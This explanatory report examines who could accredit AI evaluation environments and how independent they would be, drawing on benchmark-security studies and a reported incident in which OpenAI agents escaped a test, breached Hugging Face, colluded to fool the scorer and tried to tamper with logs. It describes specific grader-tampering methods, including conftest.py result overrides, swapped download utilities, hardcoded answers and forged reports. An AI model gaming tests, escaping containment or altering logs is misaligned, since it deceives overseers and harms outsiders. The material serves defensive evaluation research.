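# Who could accredit AI evaluation environments, and how independent the accreditors would be

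## Evaluation environments, accreditation and independence

An AI evaluation environment is everything that a test of an AI system runs in: the task, the computer the system works on, the tools it may use, the program or person that scores the outcome, the rules on network access, and the logs. Researchers use the scores to track progress, and companies use them to choose which model to deploy. A score is only as reliable as the environment that produced it, and many of the tested systems are now agents, AI models that run commands and edit files with little supervision and can alter the environment they are tested in. Outside bodies check and vouch for children's products and electrical goods. It is an open question who could do this for AI evaluation environments and how independent of the AI developers they would be.

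### A repair task, part by part

Suppose a tester gives an agent a small billing program that crashes whenever an invoice falls due on 29 February. Eleven of the program's twelve tests pass, the leap-day test fails, and the agent is told to fix the bug so that all twelve pass. The task consists of that instruction, the program and its tests. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can reach. The sandbox is often a container, which isolates a set of processes but shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. The agent's tools are a command line and a text editor, and the network rules let it download only software packages from one approved server. Once the agent stops, the scorer runs the twelve tests in the same sandbox, reads the report they print, and records a pass if the report shows that all twelve passed. The logs contain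 every command and its output.

Under this arrangement, the agent can pass without repairing the program, by deleting the leap-day test or rewriting it to expect a crash. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious method in SWE-bench, a widely used set of software-repair tasks. The agent's patch can include a file named conftest.py, which the Python test software loads automatically and which can overwrite each test's outcome before the results are reported. In an attack on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent replaces a download utility with its own version. When the test setup later calls that utility, it installs a doctored test runner that reports success whatever state the program is in.

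The agent can also leave the test machinery alone, look up the date that the leap-day test expects for a 2028 invoice, and add a line that returns that date for that one invoice. All twelve tests now really do pass, but the program will crash again in 2032. All of this is tampering, which means any action by the system under test that changes its result, or reaches beyond the test, without doing the task as intended.

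Copying the agent's work to a clean machine before running the tests deals with the swapped utility but not with conftest.py, because that file is copied over with the patch. A scorer can hardly grade a repair without running the repaired program, which is the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues therefore separate running the tests from judging them. A fresh machine runs the program on each test's inputs and sends back the outputs, while a trusted component elsewhere holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them. In the billing example, the fresh machine would receive an invoice and return a due date. Even if the agent's code took over that whole machine, it would not find the expected date there.

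The design assumes that the isolation holds and that the benchmark's tests are adequate. When Houlamy and colleagues ran adversarial agents against it, most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests in the original tasks. A billing program that handles only a dozen dates correctly would also pass if the tests checked only those dates.

### Wrong scores and escapes

The false passes above are all corrupted results, meaning that the score does not reflect what the system accomplished. A breach of containment is a different problem, in which the system acts on computers or people outside the test.

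These two failures can occur separately or together. The agent that deletes the leap-day test corrupts its result but never leaves the sandbox. Another agent might repair the program properly but, while doing so, find a flaw in the approved package server, use it to reach the open internet, and break into another company's computer to look for similar bugs. Its twelve passes would be genuine, but the test would have harmed an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation through a package server and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can also cause both failures with one action, such as going online and installing a newer version of the program that already contains the fix.

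The protections also differ. Cutting off the network doesn't protect a score that depends on a file the agent can edit, and moving the answers to another machine doesn't contain the agent. *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, explains that the "no network" setting applies only to processes inside the container. Custom tools and scorers run outside it, in the main evaluation process, and may still reach the internet.

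A breach during one test could also spoil the scores of the next. The same page warns that an agent with write access to a folder on the host machine could rewrite a configuration file and give later tests more privileges than the tester intended. Inspect blocks such access by default, but the tester can switch the block off.

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) say that isolation is necessary for some claims about a sandbox but not sufficient for assurance. Their definition of a sandbox also requires monitoring, a way to intervene and a way to capture evidence. They treat attacks on that evidence as a separate threat, which matters because anyone investigating a suspicious passing result may have little besides the logs to go on.

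How far to trust a log depends on who could have altered it unnoticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 on that basis. The agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the operator or provider can edit, but the agent cannot, get 1. A record locked with the help of an outside witness gets 2, because the provider could have invented it before it was locked. A record that verified hardware produces as the events happen gets 3. They add that an unaltered record may be incomplete. For example, when a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last part and raise no error.

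### Accreditation, certification, designation and registration

Other industries use a chain of outside checks to decide whose test results to believe. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this chain. For an electric coffee pot, for example, a standards body writes the safety requirements, a laboratory tests a sample pot against them, and a certifier reviews the evidence and issues a certificate. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory and the certifier against published standards for such organisations (ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories). These jobs are separate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards but, according to its *Conformity assessment*, does not certify anything itself.

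Carnahan and Phelps point out that if the standard for a coffee pot covers only the cord, a certificate is no evidence that the heating element is safe. The billing test has the same problem. If a standard for environments covered only network rules, a sandbox could properly earn a certificate even if the agent could delete the tests.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that an object fulfils stated requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an organisation doing the checking is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. A third party must be independent of whoever provides the object and have no interest in it as a user. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls is therefore still the first party, and a first party can only issue a declaration. The document lists regulators as examples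 of second parties, which have a user interest, so even a thorough check of an environment by a regulator might not count as certification in the strict sense.

In designation, a government authorises a checking body to carry out specified assessments, according to the definition that PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces from the vocabulary's 2004 edition. A US regulation in FindLaw's collection also gives the designating authority the power to monitor, suspend and withdraw such bodies. Designation often follows accreditation rather than replacing it. For example, NIST designates American bodies to telecom regulators, choosing from those already accredited.

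Of the four words, "registration" has the least settled meaning. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment*, a glossary from the American National Standards Institute, uses it for written assurance that a system conforms to requirements, which is close to certification. Elsewhere it may mean only that a name appears on a list. Under the UK government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies*, a body must pass an assessment of its competence and then be appointed by the Secretary of State before it enters a public database, so an entry shows that the body has completed both steps.

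| Act | Who does it, and about what | In the repair example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | An outside body, about a product, process, system or installation | A certifier inspects the sandbox and scorer and states that the agent cannot alter the tests |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, about a laboratory or certifier | An accreditation body examines the firm that runs the repair test, or the certifier, and recognises its competence and impartiality |
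| Designation | A government, about a named organisation | A ministry authorises the firm to run repair tests that a law requires |
| Registration | A certifier, about a system, or an official who keeps a list | A certifier confirms that the firm's procedures conform to a standard, or an official adds the firm to a public list |

"Accrediting an environment" is therefore a loose phrase. An environment is an object, like the coffee pot, so an outside body would certify it. Accreditation would go to the organisation that runs or certifies the environment. The phrase is common and convenient, so from here on it covers both certification and accreditation.

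The difference still matters in practice, because an accredited firm can build a bad environment and a certified environment can change after certification. Inspect's default container, for example, starts from a software image with a label that can point to a different image once the publisher releases an update. A certificate for the billing test would have to name an exact version, and someone would have to repeat the check from time to time. The ISO/IEC term for these repeat checks is "surveillance", and the vocabulary also provides for suspending or withdrawing a certificate when the certified object no longer meets the requirements.

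### Six questions about independence

The same vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be a wholly separate company and still lack impartiality because it wants its client to renew the contract.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a yes-or-no judgement of independence is too crude, and they grade an auditor's position from 0 to 3. An auditor that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays gets 2, and they place most third-party audits of algorithms today at this level. An auditor gets 3 if someone other than the audited party appoints and pays it, and it has rights of access that it can enforce. The scale is useful, but it combines appointment, payment and access, which can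 vary separately. A government might choose the auditor while the developer pays, or a charity might pay while the developer keeps control of the computers. Six separate questions keep these arrangements distinct, and they apply equally to a developer, a public institute or a private firm.

1. Who selects the checker? A developer that is free to choose can choose a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles.
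2. Who pays it? A checker that lives on one client's fees has a reason to keep that client content. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pool their money in a common fund, which would loosen the tie to any single company, though the industry would still be paying.
3. Who can cut off its access? A checker that depends on the developer's models or computers may lose them after an unwelcome finding. Getting access is hard enough to begin with, since AI firms are reluctant to grant it, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).
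4. Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? People overlook their own mistakes, and two parties that use the same software inherit the same flaws.
5. Who controls publication? Outsiders cannot act on a finding that the developer is able to suppress. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts redacted public reports, with full versions for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, so a good deal depends on who does the redacting.
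6. Who checks the checker? The chain of trust has to stop somewhere. As Carnahan and Phelps describe it, accreditation bodies issue their own statement that they comply with the standard for such bodies, and staff from similar organisations may assess them as peers.

Access gets less attention than money but may matter as much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A tester could write the whole billing task and still have to run it on the developer's machines, on terms that the developer can end. Among the twelve African evaluation projects in the paper, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the result follows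 partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The projects do show that, in practice, testers can control the design without controlling the infrastructure.

The problem with shared software can be quantified, at least when the checker is itself an AI system. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, if the audited system and the AI checker each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, this joint miss rate is 1% if the misses are uncorrelated and 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the checker adds nothing. To estimate a realistic ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander use an earlier experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a ρ of roughly 0.44 and a joint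 miss rate near 5%. They call the comparison only indicative because the judges were scoring text, not auditing.

It is less clear how to combine the answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade who controls the auditor, how few components it shares with the audited system, and the evidence, then take the lowest of the three grades. They reason that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. A regulator-appointed auditor that runs the audited party's own model and relies on logs that the system reports about itself scores 0 overall. The rule assumes that a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another, which they acknowledge is a requirement they have not proved the scales meet. Keeping the six answers separate avoids that assumption but gives no single number for ranking the candidates.

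## What an accreditor would have to test

Any accreditor needs a list of the ways an agent can earn an undeserved pass and a method for trying each of them. Houlamy and colleagues drew up such a list from incident reports, benchmark audits and earlier work on judging programming competitions. They sort the known attacks into six classes, and an attack may belong to more than one.

### Six kinds of interference

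An agent that can find the expected answers can pass without doing the task. Houlamy and colleagues cite one model that inspected the running software and retrieved an answer the scorer had already calculated, and another that copied the official fix from the code's stored history. In both cases the separation between agent and scorer failed. To check whether agents can see the answers in the billing test, an accreditor could plant a distinctive wrong date among the expected ones. An agent that submits a program returning that date has seen the answers.

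An agent that forges observations doesn't need the answers. Its code reports success, and the scorer accepts the report without checking whether the program works, as with the conftest.py file in SWE-bench. An accreditor can test for this weakness by submitting the unrepaired billing program with a false report that all twelve tests passed. The environment should record a failure.

If an agent can change something that only the scorer should control, it could alter the tests. The report may then be accurate, but the tests are no longer the ones the author wrote. An accreditor could compare digital fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) of the tests before and after a run. That would catch an edited test but not an altered tool that the tests call. ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that Houlamy and colleagues describe, avoids this gap. Its tests contradict the task's instructions,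 so no honest solution can pass and every pass is evidence of cheating.

Test cases interfere with each other when one leaves something behind that changes the result of another. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to write a single program that works in two languages. The tests run the Python side and then the compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. Cases should be isolated from each other, and an accreditor could check this by running them in a different order, then each on a fresh machine, to see whether any verdict changes.

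An agent can attack a scorer through the output the scorer reads. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own scorers used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a very large number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. A scorer has to reach a sound verdict whatever data it receives, so an accreditor would send it oversized and malformed outputs and confirm that it counts each one as a failed test.

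Misuse of permitted access is the hardest of the six to rule out. An accreditor can easily try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, but will find it harder to establish what an agent could do with a service it is allowed to use. A rule that lists permitted addresses cannot let an agent download packages from a server and also stop it from leaving messages there for other agents. OpenAI's agents left such messages on a package server before the Hugging Face breach. None of the frameworks that Houlamy and colleagues compared, including their own, fully prevents such misuse.

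The list also excludes flaws in the container software, leaks through hardware timing, tests too weak to detect a bad solution, and answers that are already public. An accreditor could exclude these too, but would have to say so. A customer who wants to know whether the agent can repair billing programs cares about weak tests, and a company on the same network cares about flaws in the container software.

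### Attacks on existing benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. BenchJack guides a coding agent to map where the scorer handles material that a tested system controls, search for eight recurring kinds of flaw, and then build and run an exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions that a tested model would have.

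The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. AgentBench was the exception because its tasks are too varied for one exploit, though the attack still passed every task in its database subset. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. This count is less certain than the scores, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reported flaws are hard to verify, unlike scores. The count is also a poor guide to severity, because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one.

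In the repair experiment, which matters more for accreditation, a coding agent patched the benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches turned out to have cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. An accreditor that reran only the known exploits would have approved environments that were still highly vulnerable.

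The benchmarks that stayed secure had strong isolation, consistent scoring rules and structured outputs. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the four best below 10%, and two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, to zero. Where the agent and scorer shared an environment, patching the code did not separate them. A zero means only that this auditor, running on Claude Code, found no further exploit.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a smaller study, measured how much each defence contributes. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images or judging the sentiment of sentences. They could cheat by editing the code that computes the score or by reading the held-out test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen ran the tasks with no defence, with a scorer outside the agent's reach, with a block on reading the test data,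 and with both defences.

Scripted attacks succeeded in every episode until both defences were in place, because each defence stopped one kind of cheating and left the other open. With both defences, the attacks succeeded in none of the 120 scripted episodes for each model. Atinafu and Cohen also ran an agent that changed nothing, and their detectors raised no false alarms. An accreditor needs similar controls, because an environment that flags honest work is also faulty.

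Agents whose only instruction was to improve the score tried to edit the scorer in about half of the episodes and never read the test data. Each of two agent designs accounted for half of the episodes, so one design may always have tried to edit the scorer while the other never did. Both models were also small by current standards. There is clearer evidence that locking the scorer slows agents down. It raised these agents' median running time by 25–31%, which gives a tester a reason to switch the protection off.

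### Keeping the answers out of reach

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to counter the six classes. It applies their separation between running tests and judging them, and takes the agent's work through five steps.

1. The agent works in its own environment, which holds only the public task materials. It has at most two ways out: a relay to the company that hosts the model and a proxy that admits only the websites on the task's list.
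2. When the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed, but only from the folders meant for its work. Edited test files and doctored system tools stay behind.
3. SplitBench adds those files to a fresh copy of the original environment.
4. For each test, or group of tests that belong together, SplitBench starts another fresh environment without network access. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on the test's inputs and returns the outputs. SplitBench then destroys the environment.
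5. A trusted component called the Oracle, which alone holds the expected answers, compares the outputs with them and decides the verdict. It accepts only data of a declared form and size, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure.

Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret. The scoring code can be public, so an accreditor could publish a detailed review of it without helping anyone cheat.

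A secure environment is of little use if it measures something different from the original. Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, for a median of about $10 each. Most of the other 22 needed something the design does not support, such as a running service, special system privileges or a speed target.

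Two agents from different companies then attempted the tasks. Houlamy and colleagues ran the original grader and SplitBench on the same submitted files, and the two agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, and only the original grader used the agent's versions.

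The conversion involved a compromise in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, where SplitBench still accepts the original software's report on whether existing features work. The agent's code can forge that report. The Oracle checks the requested feature by value, so forgery alone cannot earn a pass. But in the billing test, an agent could fix the leap-day bug, break ordinary invoices and forge the report to hide the damage.

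### Why two attack campaigns gave different results

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents write 429 attacks tailored to the tasks during conversion. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

In a separate campaign, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts (75%) when the model could read all the grading code but not the hidden answers, and 117 of 139 (84%) when the model had only the task and a general description of SplitBench.

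The results differ partly because the attacks had different aims. The 429 prepared attacks tried to tamper with the grading, which SplitBench was built to prevent. The attacker in the later campaign could seek a pass by any means its instructions allowed, and it mostly found weak tests.

| How the attacker passed | With a general description | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
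| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 42 |

In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file. One attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 weak-test passes that Houlamy and colleagues gave them. In the faked implementations, the agent's code took over the adapter's process and supplied the expected responses without doing the work that the task required. One conversion error that the AI reviewer missed was a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the answer.

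The other reason is that a converted task joined the set only after SplitBench had rejected every attack prepared for it, and the converting agent could revise the task until that happened. Zero successes in 429 therefore shows that the tasks met the entry requirement, but does not estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

Most of the passes behind the 75% figure came from weak tests that SplitBench had inherited, so the figure doesn't measure SplitBench alone either. Whether those passes matter depends on what the accreditor is certifying. They are irrelevant to a claim that an agent cannot tamper with the grading, but if the claim is that a pass means the agent did the task, all 42 passes by the better-informed attacker count against SplitBench.

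The later campaign also left containment largely untested. Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to escape its container or attack the relay, the proxy or the host machine, because the model's safety filters otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the code for those parts separately. The filters still stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and 264 of 360 in a similar campaign against the original graders. Both campaigns ran under an access programme intended for defensive security work. If an accreditor relies on a developer's model to attack environments, the developer's filters could therefore block much of its testing even if its access is never formally cut off.

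### What 429 failed attacks could prove

Suppose the 429 attacks had been independent trials, representative of the attacks that matter, and each had the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail would be (1 − *p*)⁴²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/429, or about 0.7%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This would be the 95% upper bound on the success rate, because at any higher rate, 429 trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

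Even this would be only modestly reassuring, because an agent that made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once about half the time.

The real attacks do not meet the assumptions, both because of the entry requirement and because the same model wrote all of them. Many may therefore be variations on a few ideas. If there were effectively only 40 different attacks, the bound would be about 7%.

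A stronger model poses a more basic problem, because it does not pick attacks at random. The 0.7% bound limits only the average success rate over a population of attacks. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 possible attacks on an environment works. A random sample of 429 would miss that attack about 96% of the time, and the average success rate would be 0.01%, well below the bound. But a model capable of finding the working attack could use it every time.

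The results of the later campaign fit this concern. The attacker passed in 16% of completed attempts when it had only the general description and in 25% when it could read the grading code. The comparison is imperfect because the safety filters stopped more of the attempts made without the code, but the attacker passed 20 of the 34 tasks with exploitable tests only when it could read the code. The same caution applies to Atinafu and Cohen's result of zero successes in 120 episodes. Its 95% upper bound of 3% covers only their scripts, not attacks that a more capable agent might devise.

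An accreditor could still obtain a meaningful bound by freezing the environment and then having a named model make new attempts with a fixed budget. The bound would hold for that model, budget and set of tasks, and a stronger model would need its own trials.

### Admission tests and their limits

An environment can also give a wrong result even when nobody attacks it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) test environments in which information changes while the agent works. In one, a clinic moves an appointment to another location after the agent has looked it up. If the agent is then scored as booking the wrong place, it may have failed to check again, but the change may also have happened too early or the scorer may have misread the booking.

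Before admitting an environment, EnvOS checks that the change happens once and at the right time, that the agent receives the information it should, and that the task remains possible. A script that follows a correct route must succeed, and deliberately flawed scripts must fail in the expected way. The scorer must also accept sound records and reject damaged ones. If a check cannot run, EnvOS treats that as an error and blocks admission. This is a sensible rule for an accreditor, who might otherwise count a missing test as a pass.

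These admission tests for three supplementary environments consist of 389 assertions, or statements that software can check, in 19 suites. Kadu and colleagues call the result a bounded certifier and not a proof. Each assertion covers a particular scripted route or known fault. Passing all 389 doesn't show that a real agent will follow one of those routes, or that the suites include every kind of fault.

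When Kadu and colleagues tested the system's grading, EnvOS accepted none of 26 corrupted records whose designers had worked only from the written rules. On a second set of 39, which came from an external generator, it caught 25 and missed 14, while simple log checks caught only 4. Kadu and colleagues also recheck verdicts with separately written code, but they point out that the same team wrote both versions and that both read the same archive, so the two could agree on a wrong answer. An outside accreditor that brought its own corrupted records would test for faults the builders had not thought of.

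### The weakest-link rule

After these tests, an accreditor would have several findings of unequal strength. Singh and colleagues combine them by first grading the evidence on each relevant property as absent, weak, moderate or strong. A property is relevant if its failure alone would invalidate the claim. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest of those grades:

Strength of claim *D* = min *e*(*d*), over every property *d* that *D* depends on, where *e*(*d*) is the grade for that property.

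If the evidence is unclear, it counts as absent.

Suppose an accreditor grades the billing environment strong on answer secrecy and network controls, moderate on isolation between test cases, and weak on test quality. The claim that a pass means the program handles leap years correctly would be weak. The narrower claim that the agent did not tamper with the scoring could be moderate, because it does not depend on test quality. Better network controls would not strengthen either claim.

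One of Singh and colleagues' examples is of agents that complete tasks on practice websites with simulated tools. There can be strong evidence that such an environment records what the agent did and that the test can be repeated. The environment supports a claim about completing tasks with the practice tools, but not the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts, because nobody has tested whether the permission controls would contain it there.

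The rule also shows that the evidence behind the lowest grades most needs protection. Inflating a grade that was already strong does not make the claim look stronger, so someone doctoring the records would have to conceal every property tied for the lowest grade. They could also leave a low-graded property off the list. Singh and colleagues forbid removing a property because its grade is inconvenient, but someone has to decide which properties are relevant, and a developer deciding this for its own environment has an obvious interest in a short list.

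The result is a ranking rather than a probability of safety. Strong grades on every property would not prove that the parts work safely together, and the grades depend on judgement. The rule is useful to an accreditor mainly because it stops a strong result on one property from hiding a poor result on another.

### What the certificate would have to contain

For the billing test, a certificate might contain the following.

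| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | No attack in the trials earned a pass by reading the expected dates, forging a report or altering the tests. The certificate does not cover the quality of the twelve tests or flaws in the container software |
| Version | Fingerprints of the billing program, tests, scorer and software image |
| Configuration | The agent's tools and permissions, whether its commands need approval, and the use of a fresh machine for each test |
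| Network rules | Downloads from one package server while the agent works, and no network access during scoring |
| Models tried | The name and version of each attacking model, what it knew, how many attempts it made and how many its safety filters stopped |
| Date and expiry | The last day of testing and the day on which the certificate lapses |
| Triggers for retesting | Changes to the environment, a more capable model, a new kind of attack, or publication of the expected dates |

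Fingerprints are more reliable than a version number because they change whenever the files do. In their main experiments, Kadu and colleagues record fingerprints for 29 locations in their code, along with the software images and the name of the requested model. Their software will not start a run if the live components no longer match this record. An accreditor could require the same safeguard to prevent anyone from accidentally running an altered environment under the old certificate.

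The configuration needs its own entry because the same software can behave very differently under different settings. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six coding-agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and decides which actions to allow. They planted malicious material in the files and services the agents used, then switched individual protections on and off. When they let agents act without asking for approval, the attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 95.6%.

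Network isolation reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the agents' success at their legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. A tester who wants to see an agent at its best might therefore reopen the network after certification. The exact figures may not carry over, because Zhu and colleagues used only one underlying model and studied outsiders attacking the agent, not an agent tampering with its test. Still, a certificate that omitted the settings and network rules would leave out two things that can greatly change the result.

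The entry for models tried follows from the 429-trial calculation. A clean result applies to the particular attackers tested, with their knowledge and budgets, so readers need those details to judge whether the result covers a newer system. Attempts that safety filters stopped should appear separately because they are evidence about the filters, not the environment.

None of these studies establishes how long a certificate should last. Accreditation bodies already reassess laboratories on regular cycles, but AI models, unlike household appliances, might get better at defeating their tests between visits. Retesting when a more capable model appears addresses this, and a fixed expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed or reported. Publishing the answers also warrants a retest, because 12 of the attacker's passes against SplitBench relied solely on public answers.

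The accreditor should also retest an environment after a repair, even one meant only to close a known hole. It would have to search for new attacks as well as rerun the old one, because in the experiment by Wang and colleagues the patches usually stopped the original exploit but often left another one possible.

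## Developers that host their own evaluations

The developer of the system under test is the most obvious candidate to sign a certificate like the one for the billing test. It has the model, the computers and the logs, and it often built the environment too. But its signature would only be a first-party declaration. Even an outside accreditor has to decide how far to trust what happens on the developer's machines, because tests of unreleased models often run there.

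### Why developers keep tests in-house

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Even partial access carries some risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outsider who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. And a tester often needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

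Developers also have more computing power and can start testing sooner. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, and few outside organisations could afford to run that many. A developer can test a checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) as soon as it exists. Outsiders usually start late and have to hurry. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

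These are good reasons to keep the model on the developer's computers, but much weaker reasons to let the developer also choose which runs count, hold the only copy of the logs and decide what to publish.

### Where the developer's interest enters

Depending on the test, a developer may want a high score or a low one. A developer selling a coding agent wants it to pass the billing test, but one testing whether a model can hack into power stations can release the model sooner if it fails. The developer can influence either result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing an easy or a hard test.

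A developer that hosts its own evaluation can also influence the score through the test's configuration. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A developer that wanted a low score could stop at 10 million, or supply a version of the model that differs from the one customers will use.

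Access to the logs can matter as much as access to the scores, because scores alone don't show whether a model succeeded by exploiting the test. The evaluator METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test.

Reruns are harder to spot from outside. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing the billing test on each run, and the developer runs it five times. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and of at least one failure 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%. A developer that publishes one run of its choice can therefore usually show a pass and nearly always show a failure. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outsiders lasting access to the same model, which would let them repeat a run and make such selection harder. The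 developer also decides whether to publish at all, unless a contract or a law removes that choice.

A developer with no wish to flatter its results can still run an unsafe environment, because protections slow a test down, as the locked scorer did in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, and much of the harm from a containment failure falls on outsiders. Giving someone else control over the runs and the report would deal with flattering results, but it would do little to stop a developer from rushing. That calls for an inspection before the test starts, by someone with the power to delay it.

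### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach looks more like a failure of containment than an attempt to make the models look good. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models for its own information, so it had nothing to gain from false passes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

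The environment, ExploitGym, gave the models no direct internet access, which should have protected outsiders and kept the models from finding answers online. The isolation failed at a shared internal service that had a previously unknown flaw, and the models went on to break into Hugging Face and take test answers from its database. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Hugging Face's security team detected the activity itself and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed anything. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, says that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

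In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as of security. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

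*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate analysis that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, published the same day. Within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days working together through an unauthorised message board to make the scorer accept their cheats, and they tried to tamper with the logs. One environment had therefore failed to protect its scores, its records and the outside world.

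This second report is valuable, but OpenAI set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, which leaves OpenAI's own report as the main account of the earlier warnings. Three investigators had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. However, the opening of the full report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the investigators say so.

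### What an earlier inspection could have found

An outside accreditor inspecting ExploitGym in June could not have found the flaw by checking the software against a list of known flaws. It might have found the flaw by attacking the environment, as the agents did, but it would have needed a comparably capable attacker. The model mainly responsible was internal to OpenAI, so the accreditor would have had to ask OpenAI for it.

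The other weaknesses were easier to find. Even without knowing how a shared service might fail, an inspector could have asked what would stop the agents if it did, and why a test of hacking ability ran without the monitoring that OpenAI applied to its public products. The records already held signs of earlier breakouts. An inspector free to read them would have had a fair chance of finding one, though a worse chance than METR and Redwood had in August, when they knew what had happened and in which week.

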